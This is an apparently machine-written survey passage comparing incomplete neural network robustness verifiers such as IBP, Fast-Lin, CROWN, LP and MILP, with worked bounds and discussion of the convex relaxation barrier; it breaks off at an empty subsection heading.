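# Large-scale empirical comparisons of incomplete neural network verifiers

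## The verifiers being compared and what the comparisons measure

An incomplete neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's answer stays the same under every small change to its input. It never certifies an unsafe input, but it may fail to certify a safe one. The standard test case is an image classifier, whose label can change when the pixels are altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A successful verification proves that no adversarial example exists among all perturbations up to a given size, which a search that finds none can't prove.

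Unlike incomplete verifiers, complete verifiers always decide whether the property holds if given enough time. Most of the networks in these studies consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output max(0, z) for an input z, and for such networks the decision problem is NP-complete. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, can take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. Incomplete verifiers avoid such long running times by checking a simpler approximation that contains all of the network's possible behaviour.

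Two studies ran a wide range of these methods on common networks. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, spent more than 22 CPU-years solving linear programs to find the best result that any verifier in a certain class could reach. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, built a toolbox of more than 20 verification and training methods and benchmarked them under a shared protocol. Some of the rankings in this literature are theorems and others are averages over test images, and distinguishing them requires looking at how the methods work.

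### The margin problem

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Write c for the true class of an image x, t for some other class, and f_c and f_t for their scores. The attacker may replace x by any x′ in a ball B around it. In most of the comparisons B holds every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The verification problem is to find the smallest margin

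m = min over x′ in B of [ f_c(x′) − f_t(x′) ]

for each wrong class t in turn. If m is positive for all of them, no point in the ball gets a different label.

Finding m exactly is hard, so an incomplete verifier computes a lower bound L on m instead. If L is 0.3, every x′ in the ball has a margin of at least 0.3. This proves that the true class wins everywhere in the ball, even against attacks not yet invented. If L is −0.3, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe at x or the bound may be loose.

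(The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round. Li and colleagues point to work in which attackers exploited rounding errors to fool some complete verifiers. A few of the incomplete ones, DeepZ and DeepPoly among them, account for rounding as they go.)

In practice, verifiers bound the difference f_c − f_t directly, by subtracting row t of the last weight matrix from row c, instead of bounding the two scores separately. Weng and colleagues point out that this improves the bound. The input that minimizes f_c usually doesn't maximize f_t, but a method that bounds the scores separately assumes both worst cases at once.

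### Certified accuracy, certified radius and the attack limit

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a fixed radius ε. Salman and colleagues report its complement, an upper bound on the "robust error". In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, an input counts as uncertified if the verifier does not finish within 60 seconds. A verifier with tight bounds that takes two minutes per image therefore scores zero, so certified accuracy in this benchmark depends on both precision and speed.

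The certified radius for an input is the largest perturbation size ε at which the verifier still succeeds, so ε is not fixed in advance. Studies usually find it by binary search, increasing ε if the proof succeeds, decreasing it if the proof fails, and stopping at a set tolerance. Each step requires recomputing the bounds on all the hidden neurons, because they depend on ε. Studies then report the mean or median radius over a sample of images.

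The two measures can give different results. For example, a verifier could raise the average radius by a fifth without changing certified accuracy, if no image's radius rose past the chosen ε.

Neither number is easy to interpret alone, because a low score may come from a fragile network rather than a weak verifier. The studies therefore also run an attack, most often projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the ball, uses the gradient to step toward a misclassification, moves back into the ball if the step went outside, and repeats. Li and colleagues use 100 steps of size ε/50. Every x′ the attack reaches has a margin of at least m, so the attack gives an upper bound on m, while the verifier gives a lower bound. If PGD succeeds on an input, no sound verifier can certify that input, so the share of inputs on which PGD fails is an upper limit on certified accuracy.

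In the benchmark, one small network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs, classified 33 of 100 test images correctly. Of those 33, 22 survived PGD and complete verifiers proved 19 robust, so the true number of robust images is between 19 and 22.

On most networks the bracket is much wider, and it's hard to tell whether the verifier or the attack is further from the exact radius. Tiny networks give some idea, because their exact radius can be computed. Weng and colleagues took a network with two layers of 20 neurons, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and averaged results over 100 images. Their own fast verifier certified a radius of 0.0309, linear programming certified 0.0319, and the exact radius from Reluplex was 0.0777. The best attack (a method of Carlini and Wagner, not PGD) needed 0.0806. The attack therefore overshot the exact radius by about 4%, while the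 verifiers fell short by a factor of about 2.5. With three layers the attack overshot by 19%. On these networks the attack radius is the better guide of the two, but it is still only an upper limit on the exact radius.

### Intermediate bounds and the triangle

Everything in a ReLU network except the ReLUs is linear, and linear functions are easy to minimise over a ball. The families of verifiers differ in how they handle the ReLUs.

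Nearly all of these verifiers begin by computing intermediate bounds, numbers l and u such that a neuron's input z stays between l and u for every x′ in the ball. The neuron outputs z if l ≥ 0 and 0 if u ≤ 0. In both cases it is called stable, and a verifier can treat it as linear without losing precision. Unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, are harder to handle because the output y = max(0, z) has a kink inside the range.

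For an unstable neuron the tightest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU is a triangle, given by

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle has corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper edge is a straight line between the two ends of the graph. The error is greatest at the kink, z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle includes values up to −lu/(u − l). This maximum is 2/3 for l = −1 and u = 2, and it doubles to 4/3 when both bounds are doubled.

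Loose intermediate bounds therefore produce larger triangles, which loosen the bounds on the next layer further. Salman and colleagues list this compounding among the possible causes of the gap between verifiers and attacks. Verifiers compute the bounds layer by layer, treating each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network, so a method that takes one second to bound the output may first have to run thousands of times on hidden neurons.

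Interval arithmetic and linear bounds can be combined. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes a single algorithm with a setting for each layer that determines how many layers back the linear bounds reach. The algorithm is plain interval arithmetic when every setting is zero, CROWN-IBP when it uses linear bounds only at the output and intervals everywhere else, and CROWN or Fast-Lin when the linear bounds reach all the way back from every layer.

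### How each family bounds a network

**Intervals.** Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries one interval per neuron through the network and nothing else. To get through a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, it splits W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and computes

new l = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,  new u = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

At each ReLU, interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces any negative endpoint of the interval with zero. The whole pass takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. IBP combines neurons as if they varied independently, even when they all depend on the same pixels, so its bounds on ordinary networks are often too loose to be useful. However, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that training with a suitable loss and schedule can make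 a network's IBP bounds tight.

**Parallel lines.** Linear bound propagation keeps a linear lower and a linear upper bound per neuron, so that the dependence on the input survives from layer to layer. Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

uz/(u − l) ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

To bound a quantity from below, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron's output y with its lower line if y has a positive coefficient and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is linear in that layer's inputs z, and therefore in the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier repeats the step until it reaches a single linear function Ax′ + d of the image. The minimum of this function over the ℓ∞ ball has the closed form Ax + d − ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so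 no solver is needed.

The same method goes by several names. DeepZ comes from research on program analysis and describes the enclosed region as a zonotope (a kind of symmetric polytope), but Salman and colleagues show that its bounds are numerically identical to Fast-Lin's. Wong and Kolter derived the same layer-wise procedure as a dual algorithm, using the theory of linear programming.

The lower line doesn't have to be parallel to the upper one, because any line y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses α separately for each neuron, setting it to 1 if u ≥ |l| and 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is always smallest at one end of the range of α. The area at one neuron is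 only a stand-in for the margin at the output. DeepPoly, which comes from program analysis, gives the same bounds as CROWN.

**Linear programming.** An LP verifier keeps all three sides of every triangle and uses a solver to find the exact minimum of the margin over the relaxed region. Fast-Lin and CROWN use quick, greedy methods to compute a lower bound on this minimum. The full LP verifier also solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron to get its intermediate bounds, and these programs account for most of the 22 CPU-years. A faster version takes the intermediate bounds from a greedy method and solves only the last program exactly. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes one neuron at a time can give a tighter bound than the full version.

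Multi-neuron relaxations get past the limit of single-neuron relaxations by constraining more variables jointly. Li and colleagues give the example z = ReLU(x + y), where x and y each lie in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], so the triangle's upper edge gives z ≤ 1 + (x + y)/2. At x = 1, y = −1 this allows z = 1, although the true value is 0. The tightest convex region in all three variables has two upper faces, z ≤ 1 + x and z ≤ 1 + y, which force z to 0 at the same point. Together they are never looser than the triangle bound, which is their average. The number of faces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so practical systems such as k-ReLU and PRIMA consider only a handful of variables at a time.

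Semidefinite programming (SDP) verifiers start from an exact description of a ReLU with input z and output y: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz. The equation restricts y to 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. The verifier then collects the number 1 and all the neuron values in a vector v and works with the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries include every product of two neuron values. The constraints are linear in P. The problem is hard only because P must have rank one, so the verifier drops that requirement and only requires P to be positive semidefinite. This captures interactions between neurons that the triangle relaxation misses, but it is slow. Li and colleagues report that a network of a thousand neurons takes from several hours to a day even with a specialised solver.

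### A worked example

A network with one input and two neurons shows how these methods can give different results. Let x lie in [−1, 2], and let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x + 1). The input of b ranges over [0, 3], so b is stable and equals x + 1. The input of a ranges over [−1, 2], so a is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 2. All the methods get these intermediate bounds.

The first quantity to compare is the lower bound on a by itself. IBP bounds a in [0, 2], so it returns 0, which is the true minimum. Fast-Lin uses a ≥ 2x/3, which gives −2/3 at x = −1, the lowest point of the range. Because u = 2 is larger than |l| = 1, CROWN sets the slope to 1 and uses a ≥ x, which gives −1 at the same point. The LP uses both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x, and returns 0.

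The difference a − b has the form of a margin between two classes. IBP subtracts the largest b from the smallest a and gets 0 − 3 = −3, although no single x produces both values. Fast-Lin gives a − b ≥ 2x/3 − (x + 1) = −x/3 − 1, whose minimum is −5/3, at x = 2. CROWN gives a − b ≥ x − (x + 1) = −1, because the two occurrences of x cancel. The LP also returns −1, which is the true minimum.

CROWN is the worst of the four on a and shares first place on a − b, while IBP does the opposite. Fast-Lin sits between them on both, but it beats both on a − b/2, where its bound of x/6 − 1/2 gives −2/3, against −1 for CROWN and −3/2 for IBP.

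| Quantity | IBP | Fast-Lin | CROWN (slope 1) | LP | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −2/3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| a − b | −3 | −5/3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a − b/2 | −3/2 | −2/3 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

These differences determine whether a verifier certifies an input. If a classifier's margin were a + 1/2, its true minimum would be 1/2 and the input would be safe. IBP would certify it, but Fast-Lin and CROWN would fail because their lower bounds would be −1/6 and −1/2, respectively. If the margin were a − b + 3/2, the true minimum would again be 1/2, but only CROWN would certify the input.

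There is a cheap partial repair. Tang intersects the linear bounds with the interval bounds at each layer and keeps the better of the two, so that the extra work can never make the result worse. In the example this lifts CROWN and Fast-Lin to 0 on a, and neither is then ever behind IBP. It does not settle the order between CROWN and Fast-Lin, since CROWN still wins on a − b and Fast-Lin on a − b/2. The ideal slope here depends on the question: 0 for a, 1 for a − b and 1/2 for a − b/2, each of which matches the LP exactly. (A later method, α-CROWN, searches for such slopes by gradient descent.)

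### Which rankings are theorems

Given the same intermediate bounds, the LP verifier is at least as tight as Fast-Lin, CROWN and IBP on every network, input and margin, as it is in the table. For any α between 0 and 1, the lower bound y ≥ αz follows from y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, so the region that Fast-Lin or CROWN allows for a neuron contains the LP verifier's triangle. The box that IBP allows contains it too, and a minimum over a smaller region can't be lower.

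The condition about intermediate bounds matters because an LP with poor intermediate bounds can give a looser result than a greedy method with good ones. Suppose we draw the triangles in the example for the range [−2, 4] instead of [−1, 2]. Neuron b then counts as unstable, its upper edge at x = 0 is 5/3 where the true value is 1, and the LP's bound on a − b drops from −1 to −5/3. CROWN with the correct range still gets −1.

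Salman and colleagues note that the LP is tighter than the SDP in some cases, for instance when a layer has only one neuron, and looser in others, so neither is guaranteed to be tighter.

Li and colleagues nevertheless put the families in a single order of tightness, from intervals through zonotopes, polyhedra (their heading for CROWN, DeepPoly and also Fast-Lin), LP and SDP up to multi-neuron relaxations. They say that the step from intervals to zonotopes comes from their own benchmark, and the steps from LP to SDP and from SDP to multi-neuron methods from other people's experiments. Only the steps from zonotopes to polyhedra and from polyhedra to LP come from theory, and of these only the second holds for every input. In the worked example, DeepZ, a zonotope method with the same bounds as Fast-Lin, beats CROWN on two of the three quantities in the table.

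CROWN is usually better than Fast-Lin on average. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 100 images per network, leaving out those that the network misclassified. CROWN's average certified radius was 19–21% larger on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 26% larger on a CIFAR-10 network with seven. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. These results are good evidence about those two networks, but they don't guarantee that CROWN will do better on another image, let alone on a network with a different shape or one trained differently.

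Theory is also unlikely to fill the gap soon. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the smallest adversarial perturbation in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the changes to all pixels) to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. Tang found that the tightness of linear relaxations can depend heavily on the trained network itself. IBP is the clearest example, because its bounds go from nearly useless to tight when the training suits it. We should therefore expect reversals, in which the supposedly tighter method certifies less. They can come from the bounds themselves, as in the table, from unequal intermediate bounds, or from a time limit that cuts the tighter method off. The only way to find out how often reversals happen, and on which networks, is to run the verifiers side by side on many networks.

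## The view that single-neuron relaxations have reached a ceiling

The LP verifier gives the tightest bound possible for any method that relaxes one neuron at a time. Salman and colleagues computed this bound on dozens of networks and found that it usually fell far short of the true value. They named the shortfall the "convex relaxation barrier". If they are right, better slopes and faster algorithms for methods like Fast-Lin and CROWN can close only a small part of the gap between verifiers and attacks, and no single-neuron method can close the rest.

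### One limit for primal and dual methods

The argument begins by writing verification as a constrained minimisation. The variables are the pixels and the inputs and outputs of all the neurons. The image must lie in the ball, each neuron's input z must be the right linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and each output y must equal σ(z), where σ is the activation function. Only the last requirement makes the problem hard. The framework of Salman and colleagues replaces it with

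σ_low(z) ≤ y ≤ σ_up(z),

where σ_low is convex, σ_up is concave, and σ lies between them over the whole interval from l to u. The resulting problem is convex, so a solver can find its exact minimum.

Fast-Lin, CROWN, IBP and the LP verifier's triangle all correspond to particular choices of the two functions. The framework also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and extends to convolutions and skip connections.

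Dual methods look different because they drop the equation y = σ(z) instead of relaxing it. They add to the margin a multiplier times the difference between y and σ(z), and they treat the linear equations the same way. For any choice of multipliers, the minimum of this sum is a valid lower bound on the true margin, because the added terms are all zero on a real run of the network. The method then searches for the multipliers that give the highest bound. Since the calculation still uses the exact function σ, we might hope that such a method could give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation.

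Salman and colleagues proved that keeping the exact ReLU in the dual problem gives no tighter bound than replacing it with its triangle relaxation. Once the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each neuron, which is to find the z between l and u that minimises μz − λ·max(0, z), where μ and λ are that neuron's multipliers. This function is two straight pieces that meet at zero, so its minimum is at l, 0 or u. The corresponding points on the graph of the ReLU are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which are the corners of the triangle. A linear function on a triangle also has its minimum at a corner, so replacing the exact ReLU with its triangle leaves the minimum unchanged for any multipliers. For l = −1, u = 2, μ = 1 and λ = 2, the values at the three corners are −1, 0 and −2, so the minimum is −2 in both problems.

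The other half of the proof shows that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum. Textbooks usually derive this from Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the inequalities strictly. Such a point may not exist here. If a neuron's input can only take the value l, for example, the upper and lower sides of its relaxation meet, so no point lies strictly between them. Salman and colleagues instead used a continuity argument that works for any intermediate bounds.

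Primal and dual methods therefore share a limit, and better slopes or dual variables can only bring a method closer to it. The limit does not apply to SDP verifiers, complete verifiers or branch and bound, which fall outside the framework. It also does not apply to a relaxation that treats a ReLU jointly with the linear layer before it. The LP is optimal only for each neuron separately. In deeper networks, the tightest convex region around all the neuron values together is strictly smaller than the region the LP allows, even when the intermediate bounds are as tight as possible.

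### An earlier sign from exact solving

A theorem about a shared limit does not reveal how far the limit is from the truth. For that, someone has to compute the truth, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier that could do so on networks of useful size. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU, the verifier adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, together with the constraints

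y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ ua,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z. If we let a take any value between 0 and 1 and then eliminate it, the last two constraints combine into y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. The LP verifier thus solves the exact problem without the requirement that each a be either 0 or 1. When both problems use the same intermediate bounds, any difference between their answers comes from dropping that requirement.

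Tjeng and colleagues first computed exact radii for the small MNIST networks of Weng and colleagues. The best certified radius was less than half the exact one, and the gap was larger for the deeper network. This confirmed the shortfall already measured against Reluplex. The certified radii came from the earlier experiments, so the comparison adds no new data on the relaxations.

They also reported new results for four larger convolutional networks, each with 4,804 ReLUs and trained to minimise Wong and Kolter's dual bound at the radius used in the test. At radius 0.1, the exact error was 4.38%, and the best earlier certified bound on it was 5.82%. The gap between the two grew from 1.4 percentage points at radius 0.1 to 6.8 at 0.2, 9.2 at 0.3 and 13.5 at 0.4. But the earlier bounds came from a greedy method that may stop well short of the LP optimum, so one cannot tell from these results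 whether the gap came from the greedy algorithm or the relaxation itself.

### The 22 CPU-year experiment

Salman and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing three verifiers. LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's equivalent of Fast-Lin, and it sets the dual variables by a formula for both the intermediate bounds and the final margin. LP-LAST keeps these greedy intermediate bounds and solves only the final program exactly. LP-ALL also solves linear programs for the hidden neurons, so its result is the ceiling for single-neuron relaxations. Any gain from LP-GREEDY to LP-LAST comes from solving the final program exactly, and any further gain from LP-LAST to LP-ALL comes from tighter intermediate bounds.

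LP-ALL requires so much computation that the experiment needed a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The researchers estimate that testing ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons requires solving about 100,000 linear programs. At ten seconds each, that would take around 11 days on one machine. The whole study required roughly 100 million jobs, averaging about seven seconds each. With jobs this short, even small scheduling delays would have added up, so the team built a scheduler with very low latency.

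They trained networks in three ways. Normal training minimises the usual classification loss. Adversarial training replaces the training images with adversarial examples found by PGD. The version of certified training used here minimises Wong and Kolter's dual bound on the worst-case loss, which makes the network well suited to verification by LP-GREEDY.

The first experiment bounded the robust error of small fully connected networks on the MNIST test set and used the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, limited to an hour per solve, to find the true value. The second searched for the certified radius on ten images per network. It covered 27 MNIST and 12 CIFAR-10 trained networks, plus ten untrained networks for comparison. The trained networks ranged from two hidden layers of 100 neurons to nine layers of 500 and convolutional networks with about 10,000 ReLUs.

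### Certified error against the exact answer

The certified error is 100% minus the certified accuracy. The clearest case is the PGD-trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at radius 0.1. LP-GREEDY gives a certified error of 71.34%, and LP-ALL lowers it by 9.75 points to 61.59%. The MILP verifier ran out of time on some images, so the true error is known only to lie between 16.25% and 34.37%. LP-GREEDY therefore overestimates the true error by 36.97 to 55.09 points, and LP-ALL closes between 18% and 26% of that gap.

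Although the true error is uncertain, the MILP verifier proved at least 65.63% of the images robust, while LP-ALL certified 38.41%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network is provably robust, but no single-neuron relaxation of the network can certify this, no matter how long it runs.

The same arithmetic for the other networks of this shape gives a more mixed picture.

| Training | Radius | True error (%) | LP-ALL (%) | LP-GREEDY (%) | Share of gap closed |
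|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 | 35–40% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 | 18–37% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 53.37–94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 | 3–27% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 | 36–44% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 6.11–11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 | 36–45% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 | 18–26% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 | 28% |
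| Certified | 0.2 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 | 78% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 | 95% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 87.89 | 90% |

On normally trained and PGD-trained networks, LP-ALL always closes less than half of the gap, and it does worst at the largest radii. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in later verifiers built on LP relaxations, where more neurons become unstable and the relaxation gets looser as the radius grows. At the smallest radii, though, LP-ALL makes a substantial gain, removing more than a third of LP-GREEDY's excess.

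Certified training changes the result. At radii of 0.2 and above, LP-ALL closes 78% to 95% of the gap and comes within 1.2 points of the exact error. On these three networks it is closer to the exact error than the PGD attack, which underestimates it by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Salman and colleagues give these results little weight because the improvement is only four to seven points and the networks are poor classifiers. The one trained for radius 0.3 misclassifies 39% of unaltered digits. This is a fair objection to using the networks, but the results still show that the ceiling depends on the weights as well as the relaxation.

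Unstable neurons probably account for much of this, since the relaxation is exact for stable ones. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs each at radius 0.1. The network with certified training averaged 121 unstable neurons per image, and the one with PGD training averaged 546. Having fewer unstable neurons also helps the exact solver, which took 3.5 seconds per image on the first network and 136 on the second. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, too, the MILP verifier finished every image on the networks with certified training, so LP-ALL came close to the exact answer mainly where a complete verifier could also compute it.

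The linear programs showed the opposite trend, and took longer to solve on robustly trained networks than on normal ones. Salman and colleagues suggest this is because their code, unlike the MILP verifier, did not simplify stable neurons.

### Certified radius against the attack

Exact answers were infeasible to compute for the larger networks, so Salman and colleagues compared certified radii with the smallest perturbation that PGD could find. They report the median percentage gap, defined as (PGD radius − certified radius)/(PGD radius). A gap g means that the PGD radius is 1/(1 − g) times the certified radius, so a gap of 61.40% corresponds to a ratio of 2.59.

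They summarize the MNIST results by saying that certified radii on normally trained and PGD-trained networks are "1.5 to 5 times smaller" than the attack radii. This range fits LP-ALL well, whose median gaps convert to ratios between 1.49 and 4.77, but it understates the gap for LP-GREEDY, whose ratios run from 1.57 to 6.49. On networks with certified training, LP-ALL's ratios are between 1.22 and 1.44.

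On CIFAR-10 the stated range is 1.5 to 2, and the converted gaps are 1.33 to 2.10 for LP-ALL and 1.53 to 2.42 for LP-GREEDY. The ranking of training methods by how well they suit the LP held on MNIST but did not hold on CIFAR-10, where certified training mostly loses its advantage. Certified training gives the smallest LP-ALL gap in only one of the four architectures, while PGD training gives the smallest in two and normal training in one. However, ten images per network are too few to conclude much from the order within one architecture.

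The gain from LP-ALL looks small against attack radii several times larger, but it depends strongly on network depth. The following are mean radii, in thousandths, for normally trained MNIST networks. CNN-DEEP-1 has two convolutional layers and CNN-DEEP-2 has four.

| Network | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD | LP-ALL ÷ LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 | 14.19 | 15.11 | 15.83 | 28.14 | 1.12 |
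| 9 layers of 100 | 11.35 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 31.37 | 1.25 |
| 9 layers of 500 | 12.64 | 13.27 | 16.84 | 45.84 | 1.33 |
| CNN-DEEP-1 | 15.21 | 16.78 | 19.58 | 44.79 | 1.29 |
| CNN-DEEP-2 | 6.12 | 6.42 | 8.76 | 43.32 | 1.43 |

Going from two to nine layers of 100 neurons raises the gain from 12% to 25%, and on CNN-DEEP-2 the gain reaches 43%. The LP-LAST column shows that solving the last program exactly raises the radius on CNN-DEEP-2 by only 5%. Using exact intermediate bounds then adds another 36%. With two layers, the two steps contribute about equally. We would expect this if errors in the intermediate bounds compound from layer to layer. Most of the benefit in deep networks therefore comes from the part of LP-ALL that takes the most computation, solving two linear programs per hidden neuron.

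PGD-trained networks show the same trend. The gain rises from 5% with two layers of 100 neurons to 31% with nine, and from 6% to 10% between the two convolutional networks. Gains on the CIFAR-10 networks lie between 8% and 22%, but these networks differ in width and not in depth, so the results can't show whether the gain grows with depth.

A gain of 43% seems significant, but it is less so relative to the gap that remains, because depth also widens the gap between the attack and the certificate. LP-ALL closes 12% of the gap between LP-GREEDY and PGD on the two-layer network, 14% on the network with nine layers of 100, and 7% on CNN-DEEP-2. By this measure, the LP makes no more progress on deep networks than on shallow ones.

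The comparison overstates each gap because PGD overestimates the exact radius, which weakens the case for a ceiling. This overestimate accounted for only a small share of the gap on the toy networks of Weng and colleagues, who used a different attack. On the other hand, LP-GREEDY is not the best of the fast methods, since CROWN certified larger radii than Fast-Lin in the tests of Zhang and colleagues. If something similar holds here, CROWN already achieves part of LP-ALL's gain over LP-GREEDY, and single-neuron methods have less room to improve than the table suggests.

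### Ten images and a coarse search

The radius experiment required a lot of computation, but each mean and median comes from only ten images, and three of the MNIST networks with certified training have no results. Ten images are enough to establish that PGD's radius exceeds LP-ALL's by about half or more on all 20 normally trained and PGD-trained MNIST networks. They are weak evidence that the gain is larger on one architecture than on another when the two figures are close.

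The search was also coarse for LP-LAST and LP-ALL. It stopped as soon as the radius changed by less than 5% of LP-GREEDY's value. LP-GREEDY is fast, so its own search continued until the radius was accurate to 0.00001. On 12 of the 27 trained MNIST networks, the mean radius for LP-LAST is between 1.049 and 1.051 times the one for LP-GREEDY. This regularity seems to come from the search, because the reported gain is about as large as the smallest difference the search could detect. The real gain might be somewhat smaller or larger. On five networks LP-LAST and LP-ALL have the same mean radius, probably for the same reason. An error of this size matters little for a twofold gap, but it makes the small differences between the three verifiers unreliable.

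In one entry, for an untrained CIFAR-10 network, the mean radius is larger for LP-GREEDY (0.00893) than for LP-LAST (0.00852), although LP-LAST uses the same intermediate bounds and in theory can't be looser. The 4.6% difference isn't a true reversal, and the search tolerance could explain it.

Another entry in the study probably has the wrong label. Salman and colleagues list a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons as PGD-trained, with a test error of 4.18%, a PGD error of 11.51% and exact bounds of 14.36% and 30.81%. Tjeng and colleagues report the same four numbers for a network that Raghunathan and colleagues had trained with a bound based on semidefinite programming, so the two seem to be the same network. LP-ALL's certified error on it is 60.14%, compared with 34.77% for the verifier of Raghunathan and colleagues. A method outside the framework had therefore beaten the ceiling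 by 25 points before Salman and colleagues measured it, though on a network trained to suit that method.

The LP study tested no residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's values past later layers, although its framework allows them. Tjeng and colleagues had already applied their exact solver to one with 107,496 ReLUs, about ten times the size of the LP study's largest network. It had received certified training on CIFAR-10, and its greedy bound of 78.52% was at most 1.2 points above the exact error. But the network misclassified 73% of unaltered images, so even a loose verifier could have overstated the error only on the other 27%. The result is therefore hardly any evidence about residual networks with ordinary training.

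### Training around the ceiling

Salman and colleagues qualify their conclusion. Someone who wants a network with low certified error can choose the network as well as the verifier, and training may produce weights for which a loose relaxation is accurate. They cite the IBP-trained networks of Gowal and colleagues, which had the best verified accuracy at the time. The ceiling need not be an obstacle for this purpose, and it matters most to people who must verify a network that someone else trained for accuracy alone.

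Their further claim that tighter estimates should lead to better results in all cases has not held up for training. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that IBP had consistently trained better networks than tighter relaxations had, and that all the leading certified-training methods of the time were based on it. They cite Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training loss much harder to optimise. However, IBP constrains networks heavily, which severely reduces their ordinary accuracy.

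Training can't completely remove the ceiling either. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y), the larger of two numbers, has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs, whatever its weights. A simple network for this function is y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both range from 0 to 1, the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1. At x = y = 1 that input is 0, where the triangle allows an output of up to 1/2. The upper bound on max(x, y) is therefore 1.5, although the true value never exceeds 1. A different network might have exact bounds on this box, but its bounds would be loose on some other box. This happens even though the exact bounds are easy to compute directly. Since max(x, y) never decreases when x or y increases, its smallest and largest values are at two corners of the box.

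The limits are milder for networks with a single input variable. Baader and colleagues showed that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be encoded by a network that the triangle relaxation analyses exactly. This also holds for DeepPoly-style bounds, but not for IBP. There are exponentially more such networks for the triangle relaxation than for DeepPoly, so the triangle relaxation might be better for training if the optimisation problems could be solved.

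Most later work accepts the ceiling for single-neuron methods. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes their precision as "inherently limited" by it. Salman and colleagues had named three places where the framework loses precision: it relaxes each layer over a box that ignores how the layer's neurons vary together, it accumulates error from layer to layer, and it loses a little at every unstable neuron. A method that improves on any of these might pass the ceiling. A year after the original study, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) reported a fast algorithm that surpassed the strongest one possible under the ceiling. Chiu and colleagues trace the remaining looseness of α-CROWN within each layer to the box. Relaxing several neurons together also has a limit. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex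 Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that such relaxations remain inexact on some networks even if they treat every neuron in a layer jointly, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

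## The view that tighter relaxations repay their cost

The ceiling applies only to verifiers that treat each neuron's output as a function of that neuron's input alone. Several groups have built verifiers outside that class, and they argue that the extra precision is worth the extra computation. Their best evidence comes from four normally trained, fully connected MNIST networks. Of the images that survived an attack on these networks, the LP verifier certified 24% to 38%, while PRIMA, which constrains neurons in groups of three, certified 52% to 77%.

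### More inputs for one neuron

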